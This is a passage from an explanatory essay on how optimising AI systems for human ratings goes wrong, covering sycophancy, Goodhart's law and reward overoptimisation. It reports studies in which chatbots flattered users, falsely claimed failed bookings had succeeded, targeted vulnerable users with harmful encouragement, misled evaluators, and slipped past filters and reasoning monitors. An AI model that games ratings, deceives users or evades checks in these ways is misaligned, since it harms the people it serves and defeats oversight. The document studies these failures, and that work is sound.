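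The functions needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of all people prefer short answers and half prefer a formal tone. The comparisons can look the same whether or not these are the same people, so the method may produce a function that favours short, formal answers and matches nobody's preferences. Halpern and colleagues accept this because people's true preferences can't be recovered without knowing who made each judgement. They see an advantage in not having to record identities or sort people into fixed groups.

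They also worry that a set might include extreme views, and prove that a designer can remove functions that disagree too often with the population without losing too much accuracy. The guarantee is loose, though. In one case the theorem allows, removing functions with up to a fifth of the total weight could raise the error from 0.0001 to 0.044. More importantly, a measure of disagreement doesn't distinguish dangerous views from unpopular ones. A designer who removes outliers to keep out cruelty may also remove the views of a small minority the method was supposed to protect.

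The method also uses only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. In the conference example, the people who can't climb the stairs would get a weight of 0.2, the same as 20 people who slightly preferred the plain hotel's curtains. The conference also needs a single hotel, and choosing it at random by weight would put everyone in the grand hotel four times out of five.

### A reward model for each person

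In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) build a separate reward model for each person through a conversation. They start from the idea that people often form an opinion about a new situation only as they think about it. If so, a quick rating would record a view that the person might change after a minute's thought.

Their system first groups recordings of an agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the person a typical example from each group. She says whether the behaviour is, for instance, respectful, and why. A language model then guesses what she based her judgements on and suggests other things she could consider, and she says whether they matter to her. Next, the system looks for the example it is least sure about, using

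uncertainty = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

where p₁ and p₀ are the model's probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful". An example at 55% and 45% has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one at 95% and 5% has only 0.1. After she has explained her view of the uncertain example, the language model uses the whole conversation to judge new ones.

The researchers tested this with 30 people, using GPT-3.5. In the first study, 21 participants judged whether an agent was behaving respectfully as it picked apples in a small grid world where other agents had their own orchards. In the second, nine decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios, which the researchers used to check the model's predictions. Participants' judgements differed widely, and the models built from reflective conversations were 9% to 12% more accurate than similar ones without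 the reflection.

That is a promising result for so little data per person, but all 30 participants came from one university and none was older than 39. They also labelled the scenarios after the conversation, so the model's suggestions may have either helped them discover what they valued or put the idea in their heads. Its predictions would improve either way. Asking them again a month later would be a useful further test.

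Individual models avoid the problem with averages when each person can have a different outcome. If the conference guests could stay in different hotels, the assistant would send 80 to the grand one and 20 to the plain one, for an average rating of 4.8 and no rating below four. Blair and colleagues also see a benefit when everyone has to share one outcome, because the designer can openly choose how to combine the separate models, for example by giving priority to whoever would be worst off. The designer still has to make that choice, and can only count the people who took part in a conversation, which takes far more effort than tapping a star rating.

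## Systems that win good ratings by working on the rater

The language model in Blair and colleagues' study may have accidentally changed what participants said they valued. But training a system for high ratings can reward it for changing people's minds, because a rating reflects what someone believes about a result. The rating can go up because the result improved, or only because the person came to think better of it.

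In the earlier model of hotel ratings, s = q + b + e, the shared error b depended on how well a hotel hid its faults. A booking assistant that talks to guests can also raise b through what it tells them. Suppose a longer search would find a hotel worth 0.2 stars more, while a few reassuring sentences would add 0.3 stars to a guest's opinion of the hotel she already has. If the assistant has time for only one, training on s will favour reassuring her.

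### Four ways to influence a rating

Suppose a guest asks for a quiet room and the assistant books one above a bar. It could still get five stars from her in several ways.

| Method | What the assistant does | Would she lower her rating after a noisy night? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | Praises her for choosing so well | Probably |
| Concealment | Doesn't mention the bar | Yes |
| Persuasion | Argues that lively streets are safer | Only if she stops believing the argument |
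| Changing her values | Recommends lively hotels for years, until she no longer wants quiet | No |

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It includes flattery and often concealment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the word more broadly, for AI that single-mindedly pursues human approval.

Persuasion is sometimes legitimate. If the lively street really is safer, the guest is better off knowing that, and the assistant deserves the extra star. But her rating goes up just as much if the argument is false and she believes it.

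### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

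OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards, changed how the model used its memory of users, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

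Changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 points lower than a frank one on the main signal, and one point higher on each of two new signals. If the designers add one new signal with a weight of 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the main signal, the flattering reply scores 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2 relative to the frank one, so training still favours frankness. If they add both, the difference becomes 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = +0.1, and training favours flattery, which testing each signal separately would not have revealed.

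Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's tests for approving a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial had measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Because training had already rewarded the model for thumbs ratings, high thumbs ratings in the trial were weak evidence that users were better off.

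OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first explanation, OpenAI had also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose between personalities. That choice helps people who dislike flattery, but people who enjoy it may choose a flattering personality.

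The OpenAI case is evidence that feedback from ordinary users can make a chatbot more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the company changed several things at once and gave no figures for their separate effects.

### Why people rate flattering advice highly

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how common sycophancy is in advice and how it affects people. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of the cases.

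The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the Reddit vote. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who didn't.

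| Average rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How right they thought they were | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic versions more and were more willing to use them again. A company that trained a model on these quality ratings would therefore reward replies that left people less willing to apologise.

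The Reddit votes probably reflect American norms, some people who discussed their own conflicts may have been in the right, and people who say they would apologise may not do it. Even so, Cheng and colleagues compared similar groups of people, so the sycophantic replies must have caused the difference in how right they felt. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, and nobody asked that person what they thought of the advice.

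### A chatbot that hid failed bookings

Cheng and colleagues made the chatbot in their experiments sycophantic. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback could produce such behaviour by itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and judge its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards the replies with the best feedback and away from those with the worst.

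In one test, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot told them about the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as if it hadn't tried yet. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

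In another test, simulated users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist and said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. At first, all of them rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then made most users reward good advice instead. Even when only 2% still rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

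A chatbot gets the most good feedback by giving each user the kind of response that user approves of. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of good advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 approvals, and giving everyone encouragement earns two. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart earns all 100. A company that looked only at the total would see a small improvement, even though the two extra approvals came from harming the two most vulnerable users.

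This is weaker evidence about real people because the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and the descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the targeting also appeared without any statement that these users were gullible, and harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models too, which were up to about three times as large. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training whom to manipulate, if such people exist, but it can't show how many real users would reward harmful advice.

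### People who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers used RLHF to train two versions of the question-answering model, each with its own reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. Programs were rewarded only for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate the human evaluators, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

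Thirty-five people with experience in reading and answering questions then judged the model's answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
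| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more accurate after training. The question-answering models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the model's faulty programs often passed.

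*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported serious problems with this experiment. All three researchers accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and Carroll had co-led the simulated-user study. But the code for the question-answering task cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models didn't receive the passages at all. Training could therefore reward an argument for sounding right without any check on whether the answer was correct.

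With the full passages, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the ChatbotArena reward. The newer model barely improved with the shortened passages, but unlike in the original setup, its accuracy didn't fall while its reward rose. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the evaluation with people. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off.

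Wen said the reward models were deliberately not shown the whole text, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen all of it either. Those judges had other help, however, so the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is better evidence of what happens when a reward depends on how convincing an answer sounds and can't depend on whether it is true. Many reviewers are in a similar position. A hotel guest, for example, usually can't check an assistant's claim that every cheaper room is taken.

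### How persuasive newer models are

The models in these two experiments were small, and current ones are much better at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or an AI.

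The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. They helped choose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They raised people's agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by 21p.

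AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups, the average number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how far people's views moved, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

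People were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that it had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A chatbot trained on people's answers to "Did you learn something?" could therefore do well by making many claims without checking them.

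The researchers told the models to persuade, so the results show what the models can do when asked. The experiments didn't test whether training for good ratings would make a current model use this ability without being asked.

### Changing the next generation's values

*How AI could workaround goals if rated by people*, a forum post, extends the idea to changing people's values. Its author imagines that AI might raise children, and points out that it can already influence the beliefs of the many people who talk to it. After twenty or thirty years, most people might hold different values from people today. They could then sincerely approve of things that today's raters would have rejected.

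The best evidence against AI reshaping people's values is that persuasion fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to reshape anyone's values. But people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and the researchers did not test whether the effects add up. The participants were also adults discussing policies, and their views may be more settled than a child's.

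A more basic objection is that values have always changed between generations, sometimes for the better, so freezing today's values would be a mistake too. The post's author similarly argues that people revise their values as they think about them, so aligning an AI once would not be enough. One suggested answer is to have people keep rating what the AI does. But those ratings can't show whether people reasoned their way to new values or a chatbot gradually led them there, because they would approve of the result either way.

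The author's other scenario, like one in the *AGI Safety FAQ* thread, involves robots that pass as people. In the author's version, the robots fool everyone, not only the AI's own program, so their apparent values would count as human values, and whoever controlled the robots could influence what "human values" meant. Such robots are a distant prospect, but the scenario poses a problem for the personhood credentials described earlier, which rely on AI systems being unable to pass as people in the physical world.

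### Making trust the goal

Another proposal from a web forum is to build a highly capable AI whose goal is to maximise trust. Its supporter argues that this goal discourages cheating, because people stop trusting a system when they discover that it has deceived them. On this view, an AI that cared about long-term, justified trust would be honest.

A critic replied that somebody has to measure trust, perhaps with surveys, and that the AI would switch to deception once it was confident of fooling them. A simple inequality makes the disagreement clearer. If a lie gains g points of trust, and discovery would cost L points and has probability d, then lying pays when

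g > d × L

If a lie gains one point and its discovery loses 20, lying raises the expected total whenever the chance of discovery is below 5%. Maximising trust therefore discourages lies only to the extent that people can detect them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that people are very bad at detecting false claims during a conversation, although they might discover some of them later.

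Rewarding justified trust would solve this problem if anyone could measure it. Justified trust is close to the real target V, but a survey measures only U, the trust people report. The supporter concedes that the definition is the hard part. It would have to exclude fake trust, such as that of people the AI had drugged, and the AI would also need some restraint against deceiving people for a slightly higher score. Another participant suggested rewarding correct predictions instead, for example of the next day's stock market, which would be much harder to fake. The supporter rejected this because he meant something more like a child's trust in her mother, but that is a poor model because children often trust bad parents too.

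An action that wins one group's trust can also lose another's, and the critics feared that part of the population would find an AI helpful while another part saw it as an enemy. The supporter hoped that a superintelligent AI could remove the fears behind such divisions, and recalled the unity he had felt in Germany after reunification in 1990. A critic answered that many East Germans felt cheated by reunification, even if they didn't say so publicly until much later. If so, a survey of trust in 1990 would have missed their discontent.

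### Later ratings and outside raters

Ratings are harder to influence when people give them after seeing the consequences. A traveller who reaches the airport and finds she has no ticket will no longer approve of the assistant that claimed to have booked one. Waiting also gives persuasion time to wear off. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is a step in this direction.

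But a company that waits ten months for each rating will learn slowly, and many users will never reply. Some consequences also stay hidden from users. If the assistant talked a traveller out of her trip, she may never find out that the booking tool had failed. Someone who didn't apologise to a friend can't know whether an apology would have saved the friendship.

The delay before a rating can also be too short. In another test by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the later part of the conversation after they had decided. Those who tried it had a good experience, so training favoured replies that encouraged users to try it. The researchers admit that this setup was unrealistic, but many bad habits are pleasant at first. No delay helps with slow changes in values, because the person's values have already changed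 by the time they give the later rating.

Outside raters have an advantage because the chatbot isn't flattering them. The Reddit users, who had no stake in the disputes, saw faults that the AI models often excused. Williams and colleagues also note that a chatbot in training usually has no information about the annotator judging its reply, so it can learn to exploit weaknesses that most annotators share but can't tailor its replies to the most gullible ones.

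Raters' expertise may matter less than the time they have. Most of the people in Wen and colleagues' study made more mistakes once the model had been trained with RLHF, despite their experience and bonuses for accuracy. For the reading questions, the researchers took the correct answers from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. Giving raters as long as they need would cost more than limiting them to three minutes each, but it would probably catch more errors than hiring better-qualified people and rushing them.

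### AI-assisted checks and honesty tests

Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often failed to recognise as harmful. Users would probably have discovered the false claims anyway, but being talked out of a booking is harder to notice.

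A different approach is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a judge can see the weaknesses in each case. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI system judges instead of a person. When people judge, a debater that makes more claims might win even if many of them are false. Limiting the length of the arguments could help, since a similar limit removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters. Participants in a forum discussion also suggest splitting an argument into steps that a person can check one at a time, like the lines of a mathematical proof. That could work well for a program or a calculation, but it is harder to split advice about whether to end a marriage into such steps.

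Companies can also test a model's honesty without relying on users' ratings, but standard tests have missed serious problems. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, training on user feedback often didn't change scores on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The chatbot that targeted the vulnerable 2% of users scored about the same as the original model. Adding ordinary safety data improved the scores but hardly reduced the harmful advice, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training data. The tests didn't include enough conversations like those with the vulnerable users. A company can check how its model behaves in its training conversations, but outsiders usually don't have access to them.

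Examining a model's written reasoning or internal activity isn't reliable either. When Williams and colleagues had their chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

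The booking assistant is simpler to test because the company can compare what the assistant told each guest with the records in the reservation system. If those records are accurate, the comparison catches every false claim that a booking succeeded, however convincing the guest found it. It doesn't catch an assistant that hides a failed booking by warning the guest about the weather in New York.

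## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect measure

A booking assistant can choose badly without flattering or deceiving anybody, just by picking the highest-scoring of many hotels. If the scores contain errors, it will often pick a hotel whose score is much too high. The harm depends on how common very large errors are and whether they are related to the hotels' actual quality.

### The best of a thousand hotels

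Let V be how good a hotel really is, measured from the average hotel, and let U be its score:

U = V + X

where X is the error. Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between score and true value is then 0.71, which would be respectable for a customer rating.

A hotel scores 4. Its quality and its error have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, so on average each must have contributed half:

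E[V given U] = U / 2

The guest should therefore expect a true value of 2. When the variances differ, V's expected share of the score is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the errors had three times the variance of the true values, the guest should expect a true value equal to a quarter of the score.

Now suppose the assistant chooses the hotel with the highest score among 1,000. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 averages 3.24. U has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41, and the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. The chosen hotel's expected true value is half of that, 2.29.

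| Hotels searched | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

The chosen hotel's score is twice its value to the guest, but a wider search still finds her a better hotel. An assistant that could see V directly would find a hotel worth 3.24 among the thousand, so the errors reduce the value she gets by about 0.95.

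*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of failure the easiest to beat, because a designer who knows the variances can use Bayes' rule to discount the scores. The discount changes the ranking only when some scores are more reliable than others, since reducing every score by the same proportion keeps them in the same order. Suppose hotels' true averages vary around 4.0 stars with a standard deviation of 0.5, and single reviews vary around a hotel's true average with a standard deviation of 1. A hotel with an average of 5.0 from three reviews then has an expected true average of 4.43, while one with 4.7 from 300 reviews has 4.69, so the assistant should book the second.

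### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The calculation above shows the one they call regressional, in which choosing by an imperfect score means choosing partly for its errors. They consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal failure occurs when the search reaches options unlike those the designer used to learn what the measure means. The assistant might learn from rooms costing between €80 and €200 that guests are happier when they pay less. It will then book a €9 room if it finds one, although a price that low may mean a crowded dormitory or a fraud. The rule was a simplification that worked for ordinary prices. The measuring instrument can also fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built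 for. Star ratings have a similar limit, since a hotel that already gets five stars from everyone can't raise its rating by improving.

In the causal variant, the assistant's own actions change the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that enough windmills in one place will slow the wind that their planners measured. Similarly, an assistant might learn that guests love a small, quiet hotel and send all its customers there, after which the hotel is no longer quiet, even though the old ratings were accurate and the assistant had understood them correctly. The assistant could also influence a step between the stay and the rating, such as the guest's mood. Guests who are in a good mood at check-out probably rate more generously, so a free coffee just before the review request would raise the rating without improving the stay.

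Adversarial failure involves somebody else with different goals. A hotel chain that knows the assistant picks by stars could list only those of its hotels whose ratings most exceed their quality. The assistant would then be choosing among hotels that the chain had picked for their inflated ratings. In other cases the booking company itself creates the incentive. For example, it might reward hotels for high ratings, and they might respond by refunding guests who leave five stars. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

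The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection is correct about the thousand hotels. Goodhart wrote about statistical regularities that collapse under pressure, but the regularity holds in that example, because the true value is half the score for both the best of ten hotels and the best of a million. The distinction matters in practice because a regressional error calls for lower expectations, while the other three kinds can make further searching harmful.

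### When very large errors are common

Heavy-tailed errors can also make further searching harmful, even if no hotel cheats and nothing in the world changes. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. An error of ten standard deviations practically never happens under a normal distribution, but it may happen once in a few thousand cases under a heavy-tailed one.

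To see the effect, keep everything in the hotel example the same except the shape of the error distribution. Let X have the density

f(x) = (2/π) / (1 + x²)²

which also has a variance of 1. The correlation between score and true value is still 0.71, so a designer who checked only the correlation would see no difference between the two cases.

| Score U | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
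| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Up to a score of about 3, the heavy-tailed measure is as good as the other or slightly better. Above that, a higher score means a worse hotel. To score 10 through quality alone, a hotel would have to be ten standard deviations better than average, whereas about one hotel in 5,000 has an error of 10 or more. Almost every hotel with such a score is therefore an ordinary one with a huge error.

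Searching more hotels now leads to a worse choice on average. With 45 hotels to choose from, the highest-scoring one typically scores about 3 and has an expected true value of 1.5. With 1,000 hotels, the highest-scoring one typically scores about 7, but its expected true value is only 0.6.

An average star rating can't produce errors like these, because it can't exceed five. The booking formula from the start, R = Σ vᵢ × sᵢ, has no upper limit because it adds up stars. A hotel that bought 50,000 reviews would have a very high score.

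*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches the same conclusion in general terms. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, higher scores go with lower true values among the top scores. With normal errors, only the mild version of Goodhart's law appears. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the opposite case, where the true value has the heavier tail and searching stays useful. That might hold for research ideas, if a few are worth thousands of times more than the rest.

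### When a drift penalty cannot help

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when the KL penalty used in RLHF can keep a reward's errors in check.

They first consider a reward with heavy-tailed errors and a true value without a heavy tail. For any average reward, however high, and any amount of drift, however small, there is a policy that reaches that reward within that drift and is hardly more useful than the starting model. Such a policy behaves like the starting model nearly all the time and very occasionally produces an output with a gigantic error. With the error distribution above, a policy can raise its average score by at least 10 in any of these ways:

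| Share of outputs with a huge error | Size of those errors | Drift (KL) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | over 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 1,000,000 | 0.0003 |

When a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same average gain in score with a smaller penalty for drifting from the starting model by producing more extreme errors less often. This fails when the errors are normally distributed, because a score twice as extreme is so much rarer under the starting model that producing it even half as often requires more drift.

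The second result is more encouraging. If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of the true value. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is normal with variance 1, and only middling options, with V between −1 and 1, have any error. Their errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4, so the measure is unbiased and no error has a heavy tail. Yet the highest scores come from middling options with large positive errors, because an error of 6 is far more common than a true value of 6. The expected true value stays below 1 however high the score rises. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, the average, but with these numbers the limit is 1.) Hotel ratings could behave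 this way if guests agreed about excellent and terrible hotels but rated mediocre ones almost at random.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two publicly available reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for strings of text that the larger model overrated, and found none worth exploiting. A chatbot that produced the best such string 1% of the time would drift by 13.35 and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Kwa and colleagues note that training might never find the worst policies, even where they exist.

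A designer can avoid the low-drift trick by drawing n replies from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. A reply that the starting model produces once in a billion tries will almost never appear in a thousand draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though not for power laws, the winning score grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits how high the score can climb, but it doesn't guarantee that the winning reply is good. The assistant that chose among 1,000 hotels was also using best-of-n.

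### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues had already found that true quality does not keep rising as training continues, although it should if reward models are light-tailed and their errors are independent of quality. Most later work on overoptimisation, in which optimising a proxy further makes the true result worse, starts from their experiment.

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need the true value of every output, but collecting that many human ratings would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its judgements as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored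 the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α is roughly how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly it turns down later. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) under the first formula and at d = exp(α/β − 1) under the second. For best-of-n, the drift is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 replies gains 0.83, and choosing the best of 148 gains 1.0, which is the peak. The best of 22,000 gains 0.75, and the best of 24 million gains nothing over a single random reply.

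Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten replies to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which the gold model rated far lower. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a small model departs from a larger one, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want would add to that difference.

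Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher peaks, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The chatbot's size hardly mattered. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked after nearly the same amount of drift.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional error, which slows the gain in the gold score but can't reverse it. They attribute the later fall mostly to extremal failure. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary replies that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after the extra text stops helping.

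### Replications and revisions

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits those methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold model. Correcting for reply length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't be the whole explanation.

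*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) ran each candidate's code to see whether it worked, which is a better standard than another reward model. When a learned model chose the winners, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. When the execution check chose them, the true score rose steadily to 0.83. A program can still pass every test and be wrong, as the students who judged code in Wen and colleagues' study discovered, so the paper goes too far in concluding that reality is the one reward nobody can game. A booking company also has no program it could run to find out whether a hotel suited its guest.

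The most useful revision concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely push a reward model trained on M comparisons. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where K is the permitted drift. When K is the smaller of the two, more drift helps. When ln M is smaller, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further drift mostly chases errors. The permitted drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only about 40%.

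They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 replies per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain between training sets of different sizes. A formula with ln M in place of its square root explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1% and clearly doesn't fit. The pattern held when they added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels.

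Those mistakes were random, however, and more data wouldn't correct an error that guests share, such as overlooking the same hidden fee. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with real people and in actual chatbot training to future work.

It is still unclear whether more capable systems overoptimise more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards, getting higher proxy rewards and lower true ones. It also cites a study of models trained directly on comparisons, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of chatbot, so their finding that size hardly matters is weak evidence about models many times larger.

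### Why the true reward turns down

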